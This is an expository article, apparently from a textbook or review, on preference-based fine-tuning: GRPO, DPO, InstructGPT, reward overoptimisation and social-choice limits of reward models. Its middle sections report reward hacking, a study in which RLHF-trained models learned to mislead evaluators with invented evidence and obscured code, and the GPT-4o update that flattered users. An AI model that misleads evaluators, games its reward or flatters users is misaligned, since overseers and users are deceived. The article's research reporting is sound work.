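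The division changes what training maximises. Suppose a program marks answers right (1) or wrong (0), and a policy has probability p of answering a question correctly. Plain REINFORCE raises the average of p over the questions. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) cites an earlier proof that GRPO without clipping instead raises the average of 2 · arcsin √p. On that scale, going from 90% to 100% on one question counts about three times as much as going from 50% to 60% on another. So GRPO gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

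Averaging the loss over the tokens of each response also distorts training. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in one of 100 tokens, so training discourages long wrong answers less. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this may partly explain why the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero gave longer and longer responses during training. The paper found the same flaw in several open-source versions of PPO. Its corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO, removes both the division by the standard deviation and the division by length.

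GRPO removes the critic but still needs a reward, which can come from a program or a learned model. DeepSeekMath itself used a learned one. Descriptions of GRPO sometimes confuse the critic with the reward model. For example, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, states that GRPO needs no estimated reward model.

### Direct preference optimisation

All these algorithms fit scores first and then search for the policy that the scores imply. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, skips the search by using the exact solution backwards. If each set of scores has one optimal policy, then a policy also determines the scores for which it is optimal:

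r(x,y) = τ · ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + τ · ln Z(x).

Z(x) is as impossible to compute as before, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in the difference τ · ln Z(x) cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives

−ln σ( τ · ln[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − τ · ln[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

This loss depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to responses in the dataset. Training therefore needs only the labelled pairs and the two models, without a reward model, a critic or new samples. Each step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. As in training an ordinary reward model, pairs that the current policy gets wrong have a larger effect on the update. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

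The scores can be recovered, up to a constant, from the optimal policy in the first table and the reference probabilities. At τ = 1, the logarithms of the ratios of the policy's probabilities to the reference probabilities are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the original scores of 0, 1 and 2 minus 1.03.

### When DPO and RLHF reach the same policy

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, each set of scores that a Bradley–Terry model can have corresponds to some policy, up to a constant for each prompt. Minimising the DPO loss over all policies is then the same problem as fitting the scores and computing π*. For both methods to end at the same policy, the networks must be able to represent any scores and any policy, the reference policy must give every response some probability, and both trainings must reach their optimum. The comparisons must also determine the difference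 in score between any two responses. Gölz and colleagues note that a unique best fit exists, up to a constant, if every response wins at least one comparison against every other.

DPO and RLHF reach the same policy even if people don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, because both methods fit that model to the same data. Gölz and colleagues therefore treat DPO as equivalent to RLHF even in a population whose members want different things.

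Real datasets compare only a small fraction of the possible pairs of responses. In the three-response example, if labelers compared only A and B and preferred B 73% of the time, the DPO loss at τ = 1 is lowest when the policy gives B about 1.63 times as often as A. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.304, 0.496 and 0.2 meets this condition, and so does one that gives them 0.038, 0.062 and 0.9. Both have the same loss, but the second has shifted most of its probability to C, which nobody judged, and is about twelve times as far from the reference policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as built into the loss through the reference model, which is true at the optimum with full data but doesn't rule out this drift. In RLHF, a policy that began to favour C would generate C during training, so the reward model would score it, perhaps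 wrongly, and the KL penalty would apply.

If B won every comparison with A, the DPO loss would keep falling as the probability of A approached zero, whatever the value of τ. A reward model has the same flaw in principle, but its training usually stops while the gaps between its scores are finite, so the KL penalty still has an effect. A later method, IPO, changes the DPO loss to remove this flaw.

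More broadly, methods differ in whether they train *offline*, on a fixed set of responses, or *online*, on responses that the current policy writes. An online method can find and correct flaws that appear during training. It can also learn from prompts without labels, which Kaufmann and colleagues count among the benefits of a separate reward model. DeepSeekMath compared the two approaches in a small test that fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers to mathematics questions. Sampling answers from the current model worked no better than sampling them from the starting model early in training, when the two models were still similar, but it worked clearly better later. Because the test used correct answers rather than human preferences, it is only weak evidence of how large the gap is for chat.

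Direct comparisons of DPO and PPO have given conflicting results. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge and found that DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. In Ahmadian and colleagues' table, PPO is one point ahead of DPO on summaries but far behind it on dialogue.

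A more controlled experiment used film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence from the starting model, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores. In that case PPO was optimizing the correct objective with the true reward, so it must have failed to find the optimum. Results like these compare how well particular teams ran particular algorithms on models of up to about 7 billion parameters. They can't show that one method has a better objective, because both methods have the same one.

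### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues established RLHF for general assistants with InstructGPT, which applied the three stages to GPT-3. Most of the prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API, and some came from labelers. Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model 33,000, and PPO 31,000 with no human labels. The policies had 1.3, 6 or 175 billion parameters, and all used a 6-billion-parameter reward model because training a larger one could be unstable.

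PPO made the models worse at some standard language tests, such as answering questions about a passage and translating from French. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the objective that rewards the policy for predicting ordinary text from its original training data. This greatly reduced the declines without lowering labelers' preference for the outputs.

Labelers then compared the models' outputs on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

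The 85% overstates what the reward model and PPO contributed, because InstructGPT had also learned from people's written demonstrations. It won 73% of the time against a model fine-tuned only on those demonstrations. Labelers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful answers, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

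### Where the reward comes from now

InstructGPT's reward came entirely from people's comparisons, but developers now also use AI feedback and verifiable rewards. With AI feedback, people write the criteria and a language model follows them to label pairs of responses. Rafailov and colleagues mention this as a way to make preference data for particular qualities such as harmlessness. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the response, for example by comparing a final answer with the known solution. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this approach keeps the RLHF objective and replaces only the reward model, giving a correct response a positive reward and any other response 0.

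Verifiable rewards need no human feedback, which is why the survey calls them an improvement over RLHF, but they work only for tasks with a checkable result. About 57% of customers' prompts in InstructGPT's data asked instead for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

DeepSeek has given another reason to prefer checks where they exist, which is that a policy can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. The DeepSeek-R1 report, as quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), explains that its large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning used no neural reward model because such a model "may suffer from reward hacking". The passage concerns training for reasoning, so it does not show that DeepSeek gave up preference rewards for ordinary conversation.

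*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a training process that uses both kinds of reward. A verifier suited to the task scores responses to prompts with a checkable result. A judge handles the other prompts, for which the report gives RLHF as the example. The judge reasons in writing, then compares the policy's response with a fixed reference response and estimates the chance that the policy's response wins. StepFun trained the judge on curated preference pairs with a loss like the reward model's. In the terms used here, the judge is a preference model, and the policy learns to beat a single fixed reference response on each prompt.

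The two categories can overlap. For science and mathematics questions, StepFun found that using a model as the verifier gave results 2% better on average than a standard answer-matching program, so even a "verifiable" reward may depend on a learned judge. StepFun also added a model that lowers the preference judge's training reward when the judge reaches the right verdict by faulty reasoning. Policies trained with the improved judge did 0.5 to 3% better on every benchmark. StepFun still uses preference rewards for work that programs can't check, though one company's process is weak evidence about the whole industry.

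The change in rewards has also led some papers to drop the KL penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which rewards only correct answers, drops it to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves it out when a rule-based program marks the answers. With τ = 0, the exact solution no longer applies, and nothing in the objective ties the policy to its starting point. Dropping the penalty is easier to justify when a program checks the answers, because a correct answer stays correct however unusual the text around it. A learned reward model can badly overrate text unlike its training data.

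## When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

A reward model only estimates what people prefer, and reinforcement learning trains a model to produce answers that score highly on that estimate. Early in training, answers usually improve as their scores rise. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which scores keep rising while the answers get worse. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward hacking* is a broader term for earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward.

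A reward model may score unusual answers wrongly even if all its training labels were right. Labelers can also make mistakes or be fooled by a persuasive answer, and even a reward model that predicts their labels perfectly will reproduce those errors. Finally, people may sincerely like an answer that doesn't help them.

### Measuring the fall

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score during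 training.

The gold score rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of KL(π ‖ π_ref), Gao and colleagues fitted one curve for best-of-N sampling and another for reinforcement learning with PPO:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β · ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at a divergence of about 7.4 with a gain of 1.36, and returns to zero at a divergence of about 55.

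The researchers found these formulas by trying different shapes, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence for them. But they chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 (a divergence of about 6), and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000 (a divergence of about 10).

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, the proxy may have learned that longer is always better, and training then makes answers longer well past the point where length helps. Random noise in the proxy would not by itself explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. Responses that score 4 points above the mean on the proxy will then average 2 points above the mean on gold, so a higher proxy score still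 means a better answer on average.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher and later. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

### What later work adds

Too much optimisation also makes DPO's answers worse, even though DPO has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those in the dataset. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results of DPO and similar methods with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports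 that overoptimisation can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

The effect of policy size on overoptimisation is less settled. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites earlier work in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one under methods like DPO, but Gao and colleagues saw little difference between the two policy sizes they tested.

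Gao and colleagues also found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. Suppose the true quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of n random responses is then about σ√(2 ln n) better than average, and always picking it gives a KL divergence of about ln n. A divergence of K therefore allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). But M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and provide no information about any others. So even if every comparison is relevant to the prompt, the gain can't exceed about σ√(2 ln 2M), however far the policy moves.

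This ceiling rises very slowly, by about 37% when the number of comparisons grows from 600 to 300,000. The formula also implies that developers should let the policy diverge further only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data justifies about 0.7 more divergence.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, ln M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57%. Further tests favoured √(ln M) over ln M for the larger proxies. The trend held when noise reversed a third of the labels. The team selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did no reinforcement learning, so the result is better evidence for slow growth in the peak gold score than for any exact divergence limit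 in a real training run.

### When the labelers can be misled

In all these experiments, the gold model's judgement is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, because real labelers can choose an output that only appears to do what they wanted. They mention a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether the problem arises with language models. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program. The researchers used PPO to train the reading model against either a reward model built for the task or a general one based on users' votes between chatbots. The programming model was rewarded when its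 program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and the students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which was which.

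| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after RLHF. The reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and backed them with more believable invented evidence. The programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong outputs fooled people far less often.

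A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how far the reading results apply to ordinary RLHF. They found that the training code cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, this made 86 to 88% of the questions unanswerable, so the policy couldn't learn to answer them correctly. The reward models never saw the passage at all, so they couldn't check whether the policy's answers were right.

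Chandna and colleagues switched to a newer model, gave both networks the full passage, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training against the general reward model. When they kept the newer model and cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the earlier pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So the missing text explains why the model failed to learn the task but may not fully explain the reward hacking. The researchers did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, for which the code had truncated only about a third of the problems.

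Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were realistic, since people with little time can't check long documents either. That is true of some labelling work. But under those limits, the reading experiment tests only what RLHF does when the reward cannot depend on the truth, and the paper claimed more than that.

### When people approve of what does not serve them

The evaluators in those experiments were trying to get a fact right. Many users of a chat assistant instead want advice or support, and they may prefer a reply that agrees with them. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

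The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that this contradicted OpenAI's specification for its models, which has a section against sycophancy.

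The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because users responded well. The A/B test was unlikely to catch the sycophancy because, like the new reward, it measured users' immediate approval.

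This is one company's early explanation of an update that changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the ratings contributed. The ratings also came from users judging replies to their own messages, whereas in ordinary RLHF, as Chandna and colleagues stress, paid labelers judge answers to other people's prompts. A labeler has less reason to reward flattery aimed at somebody else. Still, the GPT-4o case shows that a developer can raise people's approval of a model without making it better for them.

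### Remedies

The KL penalty keeps the policy near responses that the reward model can score accurately. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on the weight of the penalty. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. This prevents a decline in the gold score only if developers know roughly where it peaks, and they can't tell from the proxy score, which keeps rising. Gao and colleagues warn that other training settings might give a different result.

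A heavy penalty for moving away from the starting model can also greatly limit how much a policy improves. When Raychev and colleagues trained story-writing policies, lowering the penalty's weight τ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating their gold judge gave the policy from about 380 to more than 1,100. Staying close to the starting model doesn't guarantee safety either, because a small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour a lot.

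A second remedy is to train several reward models and distrust scores on which they disagree. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes these ensembles as a practical way to estimate uncertainty. Suppose three reward models score an ordinary answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and a strange one 0, 1 and 5. Both answers average 2, but using the lowest score gives the ordinary answer 1.9 and the strange one 0. The method fails when all the reward models make the same mistake, which is likely if they share training data or a base model. A 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues reports in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists other remedies, including merging several models into one and retraining the reward model on augmented data.

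Developers can also collect fresh labels on the policy's new responses and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, and α and β stay the same. Each round then adds (d/k)(α − β · ln(d/k)), so the total is the gain from a single run plus β · d · ln k. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single run has no gain left at d = 7.4, but four rounds would end with a gain of about 5.1. They did not test this estimate, and they expect the formula to fail when there are too many short rounds.

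If the labelers are mistaken, though, new labels from the same people will repeat the mistake, and the models in an ensemble trained on those labels will share it. The labelers need help judging answers. Wen and colleagues list several kinds: splitting a task into smaller parts, generating test cases, having a model criticise the answer, and having two models debate it. They note that researchers have rarely tried these aids on subtle, misleading errors. They also tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the models from Wen and colleagues' own study.

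Users' thumbs-up ratings correctly recorded what they liked, so better judging would not have fixed the GPT-4o update. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over behavioural problems even when users' ratings are good. Developers then have to decide what serves users, sometimes against the users' own ratings. They also have to decide what counts as harm if they set a separate limit on it, as in Safe RLHF.

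### Can a policy exploit a preference model?

One argument for NLHF is that optimising preferences directly might avoid reward hacking, since there is no score to inflate. The argument has some merit, because one mistakenly huge score can dominate a policy's average score, while a preference model can at worst rate a strange response as winning every comparison.

If a preference model assigns a bad answer a 100% chance of beating every other answer, then under that model no policy can beat one that always gives the bad answer. Without a KL penalty, NLHF aims to find this policy.

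A preference model would not have to fit a single set of scores, but the work of Dong and colleagues on reward models suggests that coarse features would still limit it. In their example, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the features are the same for A and C, the reward model must predict an even split between them, and so would a preference model using those features. Dong and colleagues measure only the average error on responses like those in the training data, while overoptimisation leads the policy to produce responses unlike them.

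In Raychev and colleagues' experiments on creative writing, the judges are preference models that read two stories and pick the better one. In one run, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with a judge of the same size that reasons before giving its verdict. The gold judge's rating of the policy rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. With a judge of the same kind that had not been fine-tuned on preferences, the policy was rated 542 at that step. Across eight matched settings, ratings fell between their peak and the end of training by an average of 130 points with reasoning judges and 60 with judges that answered immediately.

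Larger policies peaked sooner under a reasoning judge. The policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of training, the one with 4 billion around step 320, and the one with 8 billion around step 130. This doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at equal divergence rather than equal numbers of steps.

In another run, 94% of the policy's stories opened with the same line at the point when the gold judge rated the policy highest. A judge that compares one pair of stories at a time can't detect that nearly all the others start the same way, and neither can a reward model that scores one story at a time.

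The policies were trained with an online version of DPO, which does not look for a Nash equilibrium. The gold judge is also a learned model and may be wrong about which stories are better. So Nash training might still resist exploitation better, but these runs count against the simpler claim that replacing scores with comparisons is enough to prevent reward hacking.

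## When people disagree and no single score fits

A reward model has to turn the choices of people who want different things into one number per response, even if nobody mislabels anything, the comparisons never run out, and the policy finds no flaw to exploit. *Social choice theory*, the study of voting and other ways to combine preferences, examines what such a procedure does.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the population is split into three groups. 40% of people rank A first, then B, then C. Another 35% prefer the order B, C, A, and the remaining 25% prefer C, A, B. The table shows the share of people who prefer each row's response to each column's, and the sum of each row.

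| | over A | over B | over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.65 | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| B | 0.35 | – | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.25 | – | 0.85 |

Each person is consistent, yet 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. This is called a *Condorcet cycle*, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about voting in 1785. Whichever response the model gives, most people prefer one of the others. Pásztor and colleagues compare the methods on a general version of this example that leaves the group sizes unspecified. With the group sizes here and no KL penalty, RLHF always answers B, NLHF answers A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, and the Leader in SLHF always answers A.

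### The scores depend on who meets whom

Suppose randomly chosen people compare every pair equally often. With C's score set at 0, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A 0.27 and B 0.34. It gets two of the three majorities wrong, predicting that B beats A 52% of the time, when the true figure is 35%, and that A beats C 57% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. The scores are close together because the majorities form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and no set of scores can match all three.

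A policy can settle on one answer even when the gaps are small. If the reference policy gives the three responses equally often, the optimal policy at τ = 0.1 gives B 65% of the time, A 33% and C 2%. As τ approaches zero, B's share approaches 100%, although 65% of people prefer A to B.

This result requires comparisons of all three pairs. Pásztor and colleagues point out that the winner can change if the dataset lacks one of them.

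| Missing pair | Fitted scores | Prediction for the missing pair | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A 1.72, B 1.10, C 0 | A beats C 85% | 40% |
| A and B | B 1.10, C 0, A −0.41 | B beats A 82% | 35% |
| B and C | C 0, A −0.41, B −1.02 | C beats B 74% | 25% |

In each case the scores fit the two observed pairs exactly, so the training loss doesn't reveal a problem. The ranking can also change when all three pairs are observed. A's score rises above B's if A and C are compared less than three quarters as often as each of the other pairs.

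Pásztor and colleagues count it as an advantage of NLHF and SLHF that their solutions don't depend on the dataset. That is true once the preference function is known, but in practice a preference model has to learn it from comparisons too. If nobody has compared A with C, the model's prediction for that pair is only a guess.

### RLHF as a Borda count

B wins when all pairs are equally common because it has the highest total in the first table. Dividing each total by the number of rivals gives the *Borda score*, an option's average share of wins against the others. The score is 0.55 for B, 0.525 for A and 0.425 for C. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet who proposed an equivalent rule for elections.

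Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, for any population, Bradley–Terry training gives y a higher score than y' exactly when y has the higher Borda score. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair compared equally often, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

At the best fit, a slight change to a response's score in either direction cannot reduce the loss. This requires the response's predicted wins, summed over all rivals, to equal its actual wins. If we add half a win to both totals for comparing the response with itself, the predicted total for y becomes the sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over every response z. This sum is the same increasing function of the score for every response, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher score.

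The argument also holds when some responses are sampled more often than others. Developers usually draw both responses in a pair from the starting model, so the responses it produces most often appear in more comparisons. If the two draws are independent, the fitted scores rank each response by its chance of beating a response drawn from the starting model. In the example, suppose the starting model produces A 70% of the time and B and C 15% each. C then gets the top score, because C beats A. A gets the top score if the model mostly produces B, and B gets it if the model mostly produces C.

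Collecting fresh labels on the new policy's responses, one of the remedies for overoptimisation, could therefore make the policy cycle through the responses. A policy that mostly answers A would produce data favouring C, the next round would favour B, and the round after that would favour A again. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy would limit these swings but not determine which response is best.

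Real reward models don't meet the third condition either, because they compute scores from features that responses share. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features cannot, in general, reproduce the Borda ranking. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) argues more broadly that voting and RLHF are different problems, so theorems about one may mean something else when applied to the other. For example, an election has a short list of candidates, while a reward model must also score responses that nobody has judged. The Borda result is best read as describing the training loss's target.

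### What the Borda ranking preserves and loses

If everybody prefers one response to another, the Borda ranking places the preferred response higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which it orders responses by average utility, or how much each is worth to people on average. People's deviations from the average must be independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each, with some unusual distributions excluded. Roughly, this means no response may divide people more sharply than the others.

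Siththaranjan and colleagues' counterexample is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions in the United States. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which benefits most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need it. A better method of fitting the comparisons wouldn't solve this in general. The researchers prove that even unlimited comparisons of every pair can't always show which response has the higher average utility, because they don't record how much each person cares.

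A Borda count also rewards people for misreporting their preferences. In the three-group example, B wins when everyone reports honestly. If a quarter of A's supporters, 10% of the population, claim to prefer C to B, B's total falls to 1.00 and C's rises to 0.95, so A wins with 1.05. If all of A's supporters did the same, C, the response they like least, would win with 1.25. Paid labelers have little reason to try this, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might.

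Disagreement can come from the labeling instructions as well as from the labelers. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a public dataset in which half the labels record which response was more helpful and honest, and the other half record which was more harmless. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the jailbreaks, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both.

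The team then trained a reward model that produces a range of plausible scores for each response, with a wider range where the labels conflict. Ranking responses by the bottom of that range cut the rate to 13.4%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard reward model. These tests measured how reward models rank prepared answers, and the team did not train a policy with them. The results still support Safe RLHF's decision to keep the two kinds of label separate.

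### A majority favourite can lose without a cycle

Borda scores can also overrule a consistent majority. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, imagine asking five people to rank three colours by preference. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green.

Blue beats red by three votes to two and green by the same margin, and red beats green by five to none. There is no cycle, and blue is both the first choice of a majority and a *Condorcet winner*, an option that a majority prefers to each of the others. Yet RLHF gives red the highest score, because red has seven pairwise wins, blue six and green two. The Bradley–Terry fit predicts that red beats blue about 58% of the time, but only 40% of the group prefer red to blue.

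Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a model should answer blue here, and add that blue would also win under RLHF if green were not an option. Green is nobody's favourite, and adding it doesn't change anyone's opinion of red or blue, but it gives red five more wins and blue only three. In RLHF the options are whatever the starting model happens to write, so chance in sampling could decide between two serious answers.

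A defender of the Borda result can reply that red is the better compromise, since all five people rank it first or second, while two rank blue last. On this view green is not irrelevant, because including it shows that two people like blue less than a colour nobody puts first, which a straight vote between red and blue would not show. For a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer, an answer that nobody dislikes may well be preferable to one that 60% love and 40% hate.

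Rankings alone can't settle this dispute. If blue's supporters like red almost as much and red's supporters can't stand blue, red does more good overall. If blue's supporters care a lot and the other two hardly mind, blue does. The reply is weaker as a defence of RLHF in practice, because nobody selected the other responses in the dataset to measure how strongly people feel. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that preference training applies a particular voting rule even when its designers intend to stay neutral about how to combine people's views.

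### When some score could match every majority

In the colour example, giving blue a score of 3, red 2 and green 1 puts each pair in the order that the majority prefers, but Bradley–Terry training doesn't find those scores. In the three-group example, no such scores exist, because they would have to satisfy A > B > C > A.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that when no pair is exactly tied, a set of scores can rank the majority's choice higher in every pair if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. These scores only have to be in the right order, which is a much weaker requirement than the Bradley–Terry formula, where the size of the gaps between scores also matters.

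Checking groups of three is enough to tell whether a cycle exists. Suppose a longer cycle begins with A beating B and B beating C. If C beats A, those three form a cycle. Otherwise A beats C, and dropping B leaves a shorter cycle. Repeating this step always ends in a cycle of three.

Liu and colleagues then ask how likely a cycle is when m labelers, at least three, each rank n responses. In the simplest case, every ranking is equally likely. With three labelers and three responses, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings, and 12 of them (5.6%) produce a cycle. With 150 responses, there are 50 separate groups of three, each with an independent 5.6% chance of a cycle. The probability that none of these groups contains a cycle is 0.944⁵⁰, or about 6%. The probability of no cycle at all is even lower, because the responses can be grouped in threes in many other ways. In general, they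 prove that the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows.

In practice, rankings are not equally likely, because some responses are plainly better than others. The second version of the theorem uses the *Luce model*, which gives each response a positive weight λ. A labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice the same way from the remaining responses, and so on. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, for example, the response with weight 3 is ranked first half the time. The exponential result still holds as long as all the weights are between two fixed limits, but the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of labelers.

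In the Luce model, a randomly chosen person prefers response i to response j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with log λ_i as the score of response i. A reward model can therefore fit the whole population's preference function perfectly, and if the weights λ all differ, that function contains no cycle, however many responses there are. Liu and colleagues, however, conclude that reward models will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences.

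The cycles in the theorem come from asking only a few people. If two responses have weights of 3 and 2, 60% of the population prefers the first. A panel of three random labelers will favour the second about 35% of the time, and a panel of 101 only about 2% of the time. As the number of responses grows and the panel size stays fixed, enough of these reversals occur to form a cycle. Such cycles are noise, so it is good that a reward model can't reproduce them.

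The Luce model also assumes that all labelers draw their rankings from the same weights, so it excludes lasting groups with different tastes. Such groups cause the cycle in the three-group example, and adding more labelers would only confirm it. The theorem doesn't show how often real populations divide this way.

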